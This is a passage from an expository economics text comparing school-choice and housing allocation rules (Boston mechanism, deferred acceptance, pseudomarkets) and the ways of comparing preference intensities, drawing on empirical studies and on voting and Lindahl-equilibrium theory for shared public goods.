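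Misreporting can make everyone better off, as it does in the three-student example when student 3 misstates her ranking. Featherstone and Niederle, in *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms*, compared the two rules in different settings. When participants knew one another's preferences, deferred acceptance produced more honest reports, but neither rule was clearly more efficient.

They then studied participants who knew only their own preferences, in a setting where no school was more popular than another. Honest reporting can be an equilibrium of the Boston mechanism here, because nobody knows which schools to avoid. The mechanism then assigns more people to their first choices, since someone who lists a school first has priority over someone who lists it third. Under deferred acceptance with ties broken by lottery, the person who listed it third could get the place instead. According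 to Troyan, the experiments also found gains from the Boston mechanism.

This gain arises without any strategic choice, in a setting where tastes are unrelated. But the theorem about a common ranking requires students to work out which schools will be crowded and respond correctly. The 72% figure also shows that some people misreport even when honesty is best for them, so deferred acceptance does not always receive accurate rankings either.

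### Estimates from four cities

To compare the rules in a real city, researchers need to know students' intensities, which lists submitted under the Boston mechanism do not show directly. Agarwal and Somaini (2014), in *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports*, developed a way to infer them. They used kindergarten applications in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2004–2005 to 2008–2009. About 400 students a year applied to 13 schools under a version of the Boston mechanism, and each could list up to three.

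Agarwal and Somaini first checked whether families responded to the rules. Students had priority at the two schools closest to home, so families living near each other could have different priorities if a boundary ran between them. Families' lists changed abruptly at these boundaries. That should not happen if families rank schools honestly, unless they chose their homes to get priority. Agarwal and Somaini found no sign that the boundaries affected house prices or where families lived.

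Agarwal and Somaini then treated each of the 1,885 possible lists as a lottery over schools and estimated its probabilities. A family that chose its list well valued that list's lottery at least as much as any other list's. They used many such comparisons, along with data on how far families lived from each school, to estimate the distribution of utilities, measured in miles of travel.

On average, students preferred their assignments under the Cambridge rule to those under deferred acceptance by the equivalent of 0.08 miles (about 130 metres) of travel. The advantage was smaller when the model allowed for mistaken beliefs about the chances of admission. When the model assumed that all families listed schools honestly, deferred acceptance was better. In another version of the model, about a third of families listed schools honestly even when a different list would have served them better.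 These families still preferred the Cambridge rule on average, because others avoided the popular schools and left more places for them.

The estimates also show why a district should not judge a rule by how many students get the school they listed first. In Cambridge, about 82% of students got their first-listed school, but only 72% got their true favourite.

In Barcelona, the estimated benefit of the Boston mechanism was larger. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, used administrative data to estimate families' preferences and how strategically they applied. They estimated that a switch to deferred acceptance would reduce average welfare by 1,020 euros and that more families would lose than gain. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, lets students in effect trade their priorities at different schools, and they estimated that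 it would raise average welfare by 460 euros. The loss under deferred acceptance is therefore not simply a result of strategy-proofness.

Two studies that asked families about their beliefs or preferences reached the opposite conclusion about deferred acceptance. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, surveyed participants in New Haven. As Che and colleagues report, families' estimates of their chances of admission were wrong by 37 percentage points on average, and many did not realise that listing a school lower reduced their chance of getting in. These errors lowered welfare by an estimated 24% compared with an equilibrium with fully informed families. Kapor and his co-authors found that switching to deferred acceptance raised average welfare when they accounted for these errors, but lowered it when they assumed that families' beliefs were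 accurate.

Amsterdam used the adaptive Boston mechanism, in which rejected students automatically skip schools that are full. *Trade-offs in School Choice* (2014) compares it with the original Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance, using preference data from Mexico City. If students are honest, the original Boston mechanism gives them the highest-ranked schools overall, followed by the adaptive version and then deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance encourages honesty the most, and the original Boston mechanism the least.

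De Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2023), in *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, combined Amsterdam's records with a survey of students' preferences. They found that deferred acceptance, which requires no strategy, produced higher average welfare than the existing rule because students made strategic mistakes under the latter. This gain was more than 90% of what the city could have gained if students had stopped making mistakes under the existing rule.

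The mistakes included needless caution. *Schoolkeuze Voorgezet Onderwijs in Amsterdam* (2014) reports that several students applied to a school expecting a considerable risk of losing its lottery, but the school turned out not to need one. An earlier version of *The performance of school assignment mechanisms in practice* reports that about 8% of students applied to a school other than their favourite.

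### Why the estimates disagree

The studies disagree mainly because researchers make different assumptions about families' beliefs, though the cities also differ. Che and colleagues observe that studies that infer preferences from submitted lists generally favour the Boston mechanism, while those that survey families about their beliefs and preferences find that families make mistakes that leave them worse off. In New Haven and Amsterdam, changing the assumption reverses the result for the same students.

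The three-student example shows how this can happen. Student 1 values the schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Suppose she wrongly believes that school 1 is out of reach and lists school 2 first, while the other two list school 1 first. She gets school 2, worth 0.2 to her. The others toss a coin for school 1, and the loser gets school 3, so they expect 0.4 and 0.3. Their expected values total 0.9 across all three students, compared with 1 under deferred acceptance.

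A researcher who sees only the lists and assumes that student 1 chose well will misread her mistake as evidence of her preference intensities. Listing school 1 first would have given her an equal chance of all three schools, so the researcher concludes that she prefers a certain place at school 2 to that lottery. Because deferred acceptance would give her the same lottery, the researcher counts her as better off under the Boston mechanism when she is worse off.

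Surveys avoid this error, but people may not state their preferences or beliefs accurately, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. In the Amsterdam survey behind the 2014 report, 65% of students with a recommendation for the pre-university track responded, and the rate was considerably lower among the others. The survey evidence is still more convincing on this point, because it tests an assumption that the other studies have to make. *A Welfare Comparison of School Choice Mechanisms* (2018) also used a survey of preferences to study high-school admissions in China. It found higher average welfare under deferred acceptance than under the Chinese parallel mechanism, which has been replacing the Boston mechanism there.

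Even the estimates that favour the Boston mechanism leave out some of its drawbacks. Agarwal and Somaini point out that they could not measure the effort families put into learning which schools were competitive, and that this effort might outweigh a benefit as small as 0.08 miles. Amsterdam, Boston, New Haven and Wake County in North Carolina have all switched to deferred acceptance.

These results are evidence against one way of using intensities. Under the Boston mechanism, intensities affect assignments only through families' guesses about other families. A district could instead ask students to rate the schools and use a computer to find the best lotteries.

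### What Seattle could gain from using intensities directly

In the August 2026 version of their study, Eraslan and colleagues estimate what such a system would achieve for 898 students and 11 high schools in Seattle. They compare probabilistic serial, which uses only rankings, with four rules that use students' utilities. All four rules look for the table of probabilities with the highest welfare, but each has a stricter requirement than the one before:

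- The first requires only that no school exceed its capacity.
- The second also requires approximate envy-freeness, so that any envy between students is small.
- The third requires exact envy-freeness.
- The fourth is the welfare-maximising version of a pseudomarket with equal budgets.

Each requirement excludes some tables that the previous one allowed, so the highest possible welfare can only fall or stay the same from one rule to the next. The differences between the rules therefore measure how much each requirement lowers that maximum. The table gives three of these differences. The last column is the average gain multiplied by 898, which is the number of students who would have to move from their worst school to their favourite to produce the same total gain.

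| Requirement | Average gain over probabilistic serial | Share of the largest gain | Equivalent number of students moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | 0.053 | 100% | 48 |
| Exact envy-freeness | 0.042 | 79% | 38 |
| Pseudomarket (best found) | 0.002 | 4% | 2 |

Each student's gain is the change in her expected utility divided by the difference in utility between her favourite school and her worst. A gain of 0.053 is worth as much to her as moving 5.3 percentage points of probability from her worst school to her favourite. In the three-student example, the better assignment raises student 1's expected utility by 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.067. The difference in utility between her favourite and worst schools is 0.8, so her gain is about 0.083. The average gain for all three students is 0.093. The largest possible gain in Seattle, 0.053, is a little more than half the average in this example,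 which was designed to show the value of intensities.

Like the normalised utilities discussed earlier, this unit does not measure differences in absolute need, so it cannot show whether the gains go to the students who need them most.

### How the study infers utilities

Seattle did not ask students for utilities, so Eraslan and colleagues (2022) had to infer them. Seattle's rule at the time was not strategy-proof, and a student's list affected her chances at each school. Choosing a list therefore meant choosing among lotteries over schools, as in Cambridge.

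The researchers first used machine learning to predict a student's chance of attending each school from her list and her priorities. Her priorities depended on where she lived and whether she had a sibling at the school. They then assumed that each student had chosen the list with the highest expected utility, and compared that list with others she could have submitted.

Suppose a student places no value on Cedar and is choosing between two lists. The first gives her a 90% chance of Beech and a 10% chance of Cedar, and the second gives her a 40% chance of Ash and a 60% chance of Cedar. If she submits the first list, 0.9 times the value of Beech must be at least 0.4 times the value of Ash, so Beech is worth at least 44% as much to her as Ash. The true figure could still be 50% or 95%. Comparisons with other lists can narrow the range but usually leave many possibilities.

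The 2026 version also uses such ranges, which economists call set-identified preferences. In the 2022 method, the researchers drew one set of utilities for each student at random, with equal probability, from those consistent with her list. They then applied the rules to these utilities and repeated both steps 400 times. This avoids assuming a particular formula for how tastes depend on distance or school quality.

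Two weaknesses in the method could affect the estimated gain. It assumes that students understood their chances, so a mistaken belief about those chances could again look like an intensity. The random draws also make students with identical lists differ in how much they care, and the cardinal rules use these differences. The true gain is smaller if real students with the same list are more alike than the draws imply, and larger if they differ more.

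Preferences may also change after students apply. Che and colleagues cite a New York study in which more than 70% of the students who reapplied after their first match reversed their original rankings, mostly because they had learned more about the schools. Detailed ratings collected before students learn this would be less useful than the Seattle figures suggest.

### Why the pseudomarket gains so little

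The gain of 0.053 is an upper limit because it requires honest reports, and the first rule gives students little reason to be honest. A student who wants Ash could raise her chance of getting it by claiming that every other school is worthless to her.

Envy-freeness offers some protection against misreporting. In a large market, one student's report may have little effect on the lotteries that others get. If she misreports, she then mainly swaps her lottery for one meant for another student, and if the table is envy-free, she prefers none of those to her own. This reasoning does not cover every case, and Eraslan and colleagues prove both positive and negative results about honesty in large markets. They checked all the theorems in their paper with Lean, a proof-checking program.

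Requiring exact envy-freeness removes only about a fifth of the possible gain, while requiring a pseudomarket removes nearly all of it. In an envy-free table, the office can choose which lotteries to offer, as long as each student likes her own at least as much as anyone else's. In a pseudomarket, students can buy any lottery within their budgets, so the office can't withhold a lottery that a few students would like but that would use up places others value more.

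The market's gain may also be small because probabilistic serial already does well. In the earlier examples with large gains from a market, everyone ranked the goods the same way, so an ordinal rule could only give them equal lotteries. Students in Seattle ranked the schools differently from one another, and an ordinal rule can already take advantage of those differences.

The figure of 0.002 comes from the best market outcomes the researchers found, and there may be better ones. Total welfare is also an incomplete measure of a market's merits. Eraslan and colleagues found that the pseudomarket outcomes in their 2022 simulations were ex ante efficient. If the new ones are too, any table with higher total welfare must make at least one student worse off than she is in the market. The common scale determines whether that is an improvement.

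Before 2003, New York City's high schools made offers separately, and many students received none in the main round. Che and colleagues report a study that measures welfare on a scale from 0% for sending students to neighbourhood schools to 100% for the assignment with the highest total utility. The old system achieved at most 35%, and deferred acceptance, the coordinated match that replaced it, achieved about 80%. The move to a coordinated match therefore added at least about 45 percentage points, and better use of both rankings and intensities could add at most about 20 more.

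## Is it fair to give more to those who care more?

A rule can raise total welfare and still seem unfair to the people it serves. An equal lottery gives a family that dreads the worst school the same chance of ending up there as a family that would hardly mind. Abebe and colleagues argue that ordinal rules are bound to be unfair in some cases because they ignore such differences. Critics object that rules that use intensities may favour people with strong tastes, people who are good at strategy, or people who can take risks because they have something to fall back on.

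### Four tests on one example

The two kinds of rule give different results for the three students from earlier. All three rank the schools in the same order, but students 1 and 2 value them at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while student 3 values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Under the intensity-based assignment, student 3 goes to school 2, and a coin toss decides which of the other two gets school 1.

| Test | Equal lottery | Intensity-based assignment |
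|---|---|---|
| People with the same ranking get the same lottery | passes | fails |
| People with the same utilities get the same lottery | passes | passes |
| Nobody envies another's lottery, given her actual utilities | passes | passes |
| Nobody would envy another's lottery, whatever utilities lay behind her ranking | passes | fails |

The intensity-based assignment fails the test of equal rankings because student 3 gets a different lottery from the others despite sharing their ranking. It treats equal utilities equally, since students 1 and 2 share the same coin toss. No student envies another, because the assignment came from a pseudomarket in which each could afford the others' lotteries. But it fails the strictest test, because student 3's ranking would also fit utilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and with those she would prefer the coin toss.

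When everyone has the same ranking, only identical lotteries pass the strictest test. Anyone might value only the best good, so each person must have at least as good a chance of getting it as anyone else, which means all the chances must be equal. The same argument applies to the chance of getting one of the best two goods, and so on down the ranking. An office that adopts this test therefore cannot use intensities in such cases, whatever people report. The test makes sense if the office distrusts the utilities it collects, but it is not an independent reason to ignore accurate ones.

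When rankings differ, random priority can fail even the test based on actual utilities. Suppose Ann ranks three flats A, B, C, Ben ranks them A, C, B, and Cal ranks them B, A, C. Random priority gives Ann a 1/2 chance of A and a 1/6 chance of B, while Cal has a 5/6 chance of B. If Ann values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, her own lottery is worth 0.65 to her and Cal's is worth 0.75. Probabilistic serial always passes the strictest test. Each person always eats her favourite remaining good, so she eats only her best few goods until they run out, and nobody can end up with a larger total share of them than her.

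If an office hands out all the goods, an envy-free table also leaves everyone at least as well off as the equal lottery would, by the same averaging argument that applied to the menus of flats. This guarantee fails if the office withholds goods, as happened with the very patient tenants, who ended up worse off than under pooling. Requiring envy-freeness also reduces the possible gain, by about a fifth in Seattle.

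None of the four tests depends on absolute need, since multiplying all of one student's utilities by a hundred would not change any result in the table. To act on differences in need, an office has to compare utilities between students.

### Whose scale?

Adding up people's utilities requires a common scale, and the two scales researchers usually choose can favour different people. The first sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. The second also sets her worst option at 0 but makes her utilities sum to 1. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gus are to share three flats, and Gus wants only flat C.

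| | First scale: A, B, C | Second scale: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 |
| Finn | 1, 0, 0.9 | 0.53, 0, 0.47 |
| Gus | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Gus gets flat C on either scale, which leaves A and B for Finn and Eva. On the first scale, the total is 2.2 if Finn gets A and Eva gets B, and 2.0 if they swap, so Finn should get A. On the second scale, the totals are 1.69 and 1.83, so Eva should get A. Finn loses A on the second scale because he also likes C. His utilities must sum to 1 on that scale, so liking C, which he won't get, weakens his claim to A.

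The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that if two people disagree about which of them would enjoy something more, no evidence can settle the question, because neither observation nor introspection lets anyone compare their satisfaction. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical principle and not a scientific finding.

John Harsanyi, who defended adding up utilities, replied that people make these comparisons all the time. In an example Gerasimou quotes, Harsanyi has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and would choose which friend to offer it to partly by who would enjoy it most. He thought that we can imagine ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, and that people are similar enough for this to produce informed judgements. He also proved in 1955 that if society's preferences between lotteries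 meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and respect unanimous preferences, they must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't replace the comparisons. Kenneth Arrow had no objection to adding as such, but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

Harsanyi's example is persuasive because he knew his friends. A housing office with thousands of applicants knows much less about each one, but it can see that one has an eviction notice and another has a secure home. These facts are a better basis for comparing their needs than the numbers either would report for flats A and B.

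### A scale derived from axioms

Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive a scale from general requirements instead of choosing one directly. They look only at ex ante efficient outcomes, including lotteries. For each person *i*, let *M*ᵢ be her highest expected utility among these outcomes and *m*ᵢ her lowest. The average rescaled utility of an outcome *x* for *n* people is

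V(*x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all people of (uᵢ(*x*) − *m*ᵢ) / (*M*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ).

The inefficiency of *x* is the highest possible value of V minus V(*x*), which is the average loss per person. For the three students, inefficiency is zero under the intensity-based assignment and 0.093 under the equal lottery.

This scale produces a third result for Eva and Finn, a tie. Eva never gets flat C in an efficient outcome, because if she did, she and Gus would both gain by swapping. Her worst efficient outcome is flat B, so B now counts as 0 for her and A as 1. Finn's utilities don't change. Giving A to either of them yields the same total, so the office can toss a coin.

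Gonczarowski and Segev prove that, apart from the choice of unit, theirs is the only measure that meets seven conditions:

- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it has the lower inefficiency.
- Renumbering the people changes nothing.
- The inefficiency of a lottery is the average inefficiency of its results, weighted by their probabilities.
- Adding or removing options doesn't change the difference in inefficiency between two outcomes, provided that each person's best option and worst efficient outcome stay equally good for her.
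- When two separate groups are considered together, the effect of a change in one group doesn't depend on the preferences of the other.
- Considering several identical copies of a group together doesn't change the differences in inefficiency.
- Some outcome has an inefficiency of zero.

Restricting the scale to efficient outcomes addresses an objection that Arrow raised in 1951 to setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0. Suppose two people value x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, while a third values y at 1, x at 0.5 and z at 0. Option y wins by a total of 2.8 to 2.5. Everybody likes z least, so removing it should make no difference. But without z, each person's worse remaining option is set at 0, and x wins by 2 to 1. Gonczarowski and Segev's scale leaves out z from the start because it is inefficient, so x wins in both cases, though adding a new efficient option can still change the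 scale.

They find that, by this measure, no truthful ordinal rule can improve on random priority's worst-case inefficiency by more than 28%. Because the measure is a loss per person and not a ratio, it can be small even when a rule achieves only a small share of the best total. In the example of 100 people and 100 flats, the lottery achieved 1.45 out of 10, or about a seventh of the best total. The loss per person is only (10 − 1.45) / 100, or about 0.09, because most people could not have had a flat they valued under any rule.

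Gonczarowski and Segev intend the measure as a way to assess policies, not as a voting rule. It gives everyone the same range from 0 to 1, so an office that wants to favour people in need still has to supply its own weights.

### Families with something to fall back on

A good fallback can look like a strong preference, as it did for the student with a private school place. Omar values flats A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0. Suppose he can now rent privately instead of taking C, which he values at 2/3. His worst outcome is now worth 2/3, so B lies (0.8 − 2/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 40% of the way from his worst outcome to his best. Nora's figure is also 40%, although she has no fallback.

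A rule that uses intensities will therefore treat Omar as it treats Nora. The strategy-proof rule described earlier gives Nora a 46% chance of A and Omar 34%, but the private flat raises Omar's chance to 46%. This happens even though Omar reports his new preferences truthfully.

Calsamiglia, Martinez-Mora and Miralles (2021) formalize the objection. They prove that if people may have any utilities, a rule that is robust to outside options must be ordinal in the interim sense, meaning that a person's chances, averaged over what others may report, depend only on her ranking. Omar's case shows why this holds for three flats. A suitable fallback can lower the apparent value of the middle flat from any level to any lower one, so if fallbacks must not affect people's chances, the rule has to give the same lottery to everyone with the same ranking.

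The condition is demanding because it also prevents the rule from responding to Nora, whose preference for A has nothing to do with money. An office that can observe fallbacks can instead take them into account directly, for example by giving lower priority to applicants who already have a secure home. The theorem matters most where fallbacks are common and the office cannot observe them.

*Centralized School choice with unequal outside options* (Akbarpour, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) shows who gains and loses under the Boston mechanism. In a version of its example, 400 students compete for three schools with 100 seats each, and all rank the schools the same way. Half of the students have a place at a private school that they prefer to the second-ranked school. The other half value the top school at 1, the second at 0.8 and the third at 0.

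| | Best school | Middle school | Worst school | Private place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a fallback, deferred acceptance | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| With a fallback, Boston mechanism | 45% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| No fallback, deferred acceptance | 25% | 50% | 25% | – |
| No fallback, Boston mechanism | 5% | 50% | 45% | – |

Under the Boston mechanism, eight out of nine students without a fallback list the middle school first to avoid the worst one. They compete only with one another for its 100 seats, so as a group they get no more of them than before. But they leave most of the best school's seats to students with a fallback, so their own expected utility falls from 0.65 to 0.45.

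Students without a fallback don't always lose. In another of Akbarpour and colleagues' examples, each of three schools has room for a third of the students, and everyone values the schools at 1, 0.9 and 0. Two thirds of the students have a fallback worth slightly less than the middle school. Under deferred acceptance, these students take many of the middle school's seats. Under the Boston mechanism, they all rank the best school first, so every student without a fallback can be sure of a seat at the middle one. This raises the expected utility of students without a fallback from 0.63 to 0.9, and those with a fallback gain slightly too. But when all students rank the schools alike and nobody has priority, only those with a fallback can be certain to do at least as well under a manipulable rule as under a strategy-proof one.

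The New Haven study mentioned earlier, also by Akbarpour and colleagues, fits this account. Some children there attended a pre-kindergarten in an elementary school and could stay on without entering the lottery. Under the Boston mechanism, 52% of applicants with this option listed a high-scoring school first and 37% got into one, compared with 34% and 27% of other applicants. After the city switched to deferred acceptance in 2019, about a third of each group listed a high-scoring school first, and the shares who got into one were 29% and 30%. Only 124 applicants had the option before the switch and 80 afterwards, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their fallback was a public school place, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on being able to pay.

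Private schools can widen the gap further through the effect of classmates on one another. Calsamiglia, Martínez-Mora and Miralles (2020), in *School Choice Design, Risk Aversion, and Cardinal Segregation*, study a city where better-off families are more willing to take risks with schools. Under the Boston mechanism, these families try for the best school and poorer ones choose the safe middle school, even though all rank the schools alike. The best school then gains from its better-off pupils. Some of the better-off families who miss out on it end up at the worst school, so the middle school has the poorest intake of the three. Private schools make the best public school more exclusive, because they give better-off families an alternative if they aren't admitted. Deferred acceptance doesn't separate families in this way.

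Changing the rule does not remove the conflict between efficiency and mixed schools. *School Segregation and Outside Options* (2025) finds that when students rank schools alike but have different outside options, ex ante efficient allocations send those with better outside options to better schools. These students gain less from a guaranteed place at a middling school, so trading it to other students for a chance at the best school can benefit both groups. A city that wants mixed schools may therefore have to forgo some of these trades.

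The same concern applies to housing. According to Stanford GSB's *How School Choice Systems Create Unfair Advantages*, the economist Winnie van Dijk had been studying whether the best public housing in Amsterdam went to people who could wait out a long queue, for example by moving in with their parents.

### Families who do not strategise

Boston's school superintendent gave a different reason for replacing the Boston mechanism in 2005. He wrote that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who don't strategise or do it badly. Some economists have argued that these parents may benefit from other parents' strategies.

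Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues illustrate this by doubling the three-student example. Each school now has two seats, and there are two students of each type, one who strategises and one who always lists the schools honestly. The strategic student of type 3 lists school 2 first and gets it. The other five students all list school 1 first, so each has a 40% chance of school 1, a 20% chance of school 2 and a 40% chance of school 3, compared with 33% for each school under deferred acceptance. Honest students of types 1 and 2 have an expected utility of 0.36, up from 0.33. The honest student of type 3 falls slightly, to 0.32, because she values school 2 more than they do and now has a smaller chance of getting it.

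More generally, every honest student has a better chance of getting one of the top few schools than under deferred acceptance if all students rank the schools alike, nobody has priority, and strategic students sometimes misreport. How many schools count as the top few depends on the case. Honest students aren't necessarily better off overall, because they may also have a greater chance of getting a bad school.

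Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez reached the opposite conclusion in 2008 using different assumptions. In their model, each school ranks all students strictly, and strategic families know everyone's preferences and priorities. A strategic family can see that an honest competitor will list a school second, and take the seat by listing that school first. Honest students in effect lose their priority at every school except their favourite. Real districts fall between the two sets of assumptions. Some students have strict priority, for example because a sibling attends the school, but lotteries settle many cases. Families know roughly which schools are popular but not who else will apply.

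Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for families who had actually been harmed. They searched for lists that ranked second a school with more first-choice applicants than seats, which is a mistake whatever a family's true preferences are. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19%) listed two such schools as their top two choices, and 782 of these got no place at any school they had listed. For 63 of them, leaving out the second school would have secured a place at another school on their list.

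That is only about 0.4% of all students, but it is a minimum. It leaves out students who got a worse school because of the mistake, and every other kind of mistake. On the other hand, some of the 2,910 may have had good reason to think their second choice would have seats left, and others may have had a fallback and cared little about the rest of their list. Akbarpour and colleagues cite evidence from Barcelona that richer and better-educated parents are more likely to submit lists that look naive, as one would expect if they can more easily bear the risk. An honest list is therefore weak evidence that a family is disadvantaged.

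Laboratory evidence avoids this problem because the experimenters control participants' fallback options. Calsamiglia, Martínez-Mora and Miralles cite a 2018 experiment by Christian Basteck and Marco Mantovani in which participants with lower cognitive ability ended up at worse schools more often under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance.

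## What changes when everyone shares the same good?

So far, each person has received their own flat, post or school place. Other public decisions, such as what a town builds on an empty plot, produce one result that everybody shares. The town can't offer cautious residents one lottery and bolder residents another, because they all share the same outcome. Rankings may still not be enough to identify the best outcome.

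Suppose the choice is between a playground, a garden and a football pitch. Rosa ranks them in that order, and Theo in the reverse order. Each values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0.

| Value of the garden to each | Garden for certain | Coin toss between playground and pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both prefer the garden in the first case and the coin toss in the second. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must choose the same way in both. If it treats Rosa and Theo alike, it minimizes their worst-case loss by building the garden with a probability of 60% and tossing the coin otherwise. In either case, each of them then gets 0.12 less than they could have had.

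When people with the same ranking held equal chances of each flat, they could gain from a trade only if their intensities differed. Rosa and Theo value the garden equally, but the town still needs to know how much they value it.

In this example, the town could ask Rosa and Theo whether they prefer the garden to the coin toss, and build it only if both say yes. Neither could gain by lying. But if the garden is worth 0.8 to Rosa and 0.3 to Theo, he will say no, although she would gain 0.3 and he would lose only 0.2. To act on that difference, the town has to compare their utilities on a common scale.

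### What ranked ballots can lose

With more people and options, rankings can hide much larger differences. In *Voting with Preference Intensities*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) study the distortion of voting rules when each voter's utilities add up to 1.

Suppose 90 residents are choosing among ten sites for a park. They form nine groups of ten, each with a different favourite, and everyone ranks the tenth site second. If the town picks the tenth site, people may value only their favourites, so the choice is worth nothing to anyone. If the town picks one group's favourite, its members may value each of the ten sites at 0.1, while everyone else values their own favourite and the tenth site at 0.5 each. The chosen site is then worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 in total, while the tenth would have been worth 80 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 41.

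With *m* options, the best rule without a lottery has a worst-case loss of order *m*². A lottery reduces this to order √*m*. The loss is also smaller if voters are known to have strong favourites. If every voter values her second choice at no more than a fraction α of her first, choosing the option that the most voters rank first limits the loss to order 1 + α²*m*².

Kahng and colleagues then let voters mark the steps in their rankings where their preference drops sharply. Suppose a mark means that the next option is worth at most half as much as the one before. A single mark is then enough to distinguish a garden worth 0.3 to Rosa from one worth 0.8, because she would mark the step from the playground to the garden only in the first case.

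Marks can also help in large elections. Suppose there are *m* options and voters form √*m* equal groups, each with a different favourite. Only one group marks its preferences, and it marks a sharp drop at every step. If the lower places in the rankings are spread evenly over the options, choosing that group's favourite keeps the ratio of the best possible welfare to the rule's welfare below 4 for any *m*. A rule that ignores the marks may give that favourite the lowest chance of being chosen, and its ratio can then reach √*m*/2. These bounds guarantee an advantage from marks only when there are more than 64 options.

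However, even if all voters must mark every sharp drop, the worst-case loss with lotteries stays at order √*m*, whatever threshold the town sets for a mark. Without lotteries, mandatory marks might reduce the worst-case loss from order *m*², but not below order *m*^(5/4). Asking each person on the order of (log *m*)² questions is enough to keep the loss below a constant, as with private goods.

### A market for a shared decision

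If people's utilities are known, the town can use a version of the pseudomarket. In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) give everyone an equal budget of artificial money, say 1 point. Each person has her own price for each outcome and chooses her favourite lottery over outcomes that she can afford, taking the cheapest if several are equally good. A lottery can include a chance of building nothing, which costs nothing and is worth 0 to everyone. The organiser chooses the lottery that brings in the most points.

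The market is in equilibrium when everyone, including the organiser, chooses the same lottery. People need different prices to agree on one lottery, whereas in the pseudomarket for flats they face the same prices and buy different lotteries. The economist Erik Lindahl introduced the idea of charging people individual prices for a shared good in 1919.

These prices work for Rosa and Theo:

| | Playground | Garden | Pitch |
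|---|---|---|---|
| Garden worth 0.8: Rosa's price | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Garden worth 0.8: Theo's price | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Total | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Garden worth 0.3: Rosa's price | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Garden worth 0.3: Theo's price | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |

In the first case, both have enough points to get the garden for certain. Rosa could instead spend her points on an 80% chance of the playground, with the pitch otherwise, but this is worth 0.8 to her, the same as the garden. The garden brings in the most points, so the organiser chooses it too. In the second case, each has enough points for a half chance of their favourite, which is worth 0.5. The playground and the pitch bring in the same number of points, so the organiser is willing to toss a coin between them.

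Gul and Pesendorfer prove that equilibrium prices always exist and that every equilibrium is efficient. The argument for efficiency is much the same as for private goods. A lottery that made Rosa better off and nobody worse off would bring in more points than the equilibrium lottery. No such lottery exists, because the organiser has already chosen the one that brings in the most points.

There can be several equilibria. Suppose again that the garden is worth 0.8 to both, but Rosa's prices for the playground, garden and pitch are 2, 0.4 and 0, while Theo's are 0, 1.6 and 2. Both then buy a 62.5% chance of the garden and a 37.5% chance of the playground, which is worth 0.875 to Rosa and 0.5 to Theo. With two people, the equilibrium outcomes are all the efficient outcomes that give each person at least half the value of their favourite, which is what each would expect if a coin toss decided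 who chose. When the garden is worth 0.8, the town can therefore build it for certain or shift up to 37.5% of the probability to one person's favourite. When it is worth 0.3, the only equilibrium outcome is a coin toss between the two favourites.

### Why several outcomes can be fair

Gul and Pesendorfer defend this range of outcomes with an example about two cakes. Ann likes the peanut cake and the chocolate cake equally, while Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann can argue that the peanut cake is no use to Bob, so only the chocolate cake is in dispute and they should halve it. Bob can reply that without his allergy they would have taken one cake each, so he should get all the chocolate cake. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing a rule that allows only one outcome would mean rejecting one of them.

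The equitable solution allows both outcomes and those in between. It starts from the simplest conflict, in which one person wins a prize and the others get nothing. In that case, everyone should have an equal chance of winning. An outcome of a more complicated problem is equitable if it matches the equal-chance outcome of some prize problem that dominates the complicated one. Problem A dominates problem B if two conditions hold. For every combination of utilities possible in B, A has one that is at least as good for everyone, and for every combination possible in A, B has one that is no better for anyone.

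Four conditions characterise this solution:

- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or scale of a person's utilities doesn't change the chosen outcomes.
- Symmetry: when people compete for a single prize, each has an equal chance of it.
- Consistency: if A dominates B, any solution of A that is still possible in B is also a solution of B.
- Justifiability: every solution of B is the only solution of some problem that dominates B.

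Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the equilibrium utilities in their market are exactly those of the equitable solution. One of these outcomes is always the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximises the product of people's gains over building nothing. For Rosa and Theo, this solution is the garden in the first case and the coin toss in the second. The other equitable outcomes are Nash bargaining solutions of problems that dominate the real one.

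In *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2025), Gul and Pesendorfer extend the result to unequal budgets. When there is only one prize, each person's chance of winning it equals her share of the points. A city might, for example, give each neighbourhood points in proportion to its population.

They also show that the market protects minorities. A group with a third of the points would never prefer to swap the market's outcome for a one-third chance to choose what gets built, with nothing built otherwise. So if all residents have equal budgets and a third of them want only the pitch, the town must build it with a probability of at least one third. Majority voting could leave them with no chance of getting it.

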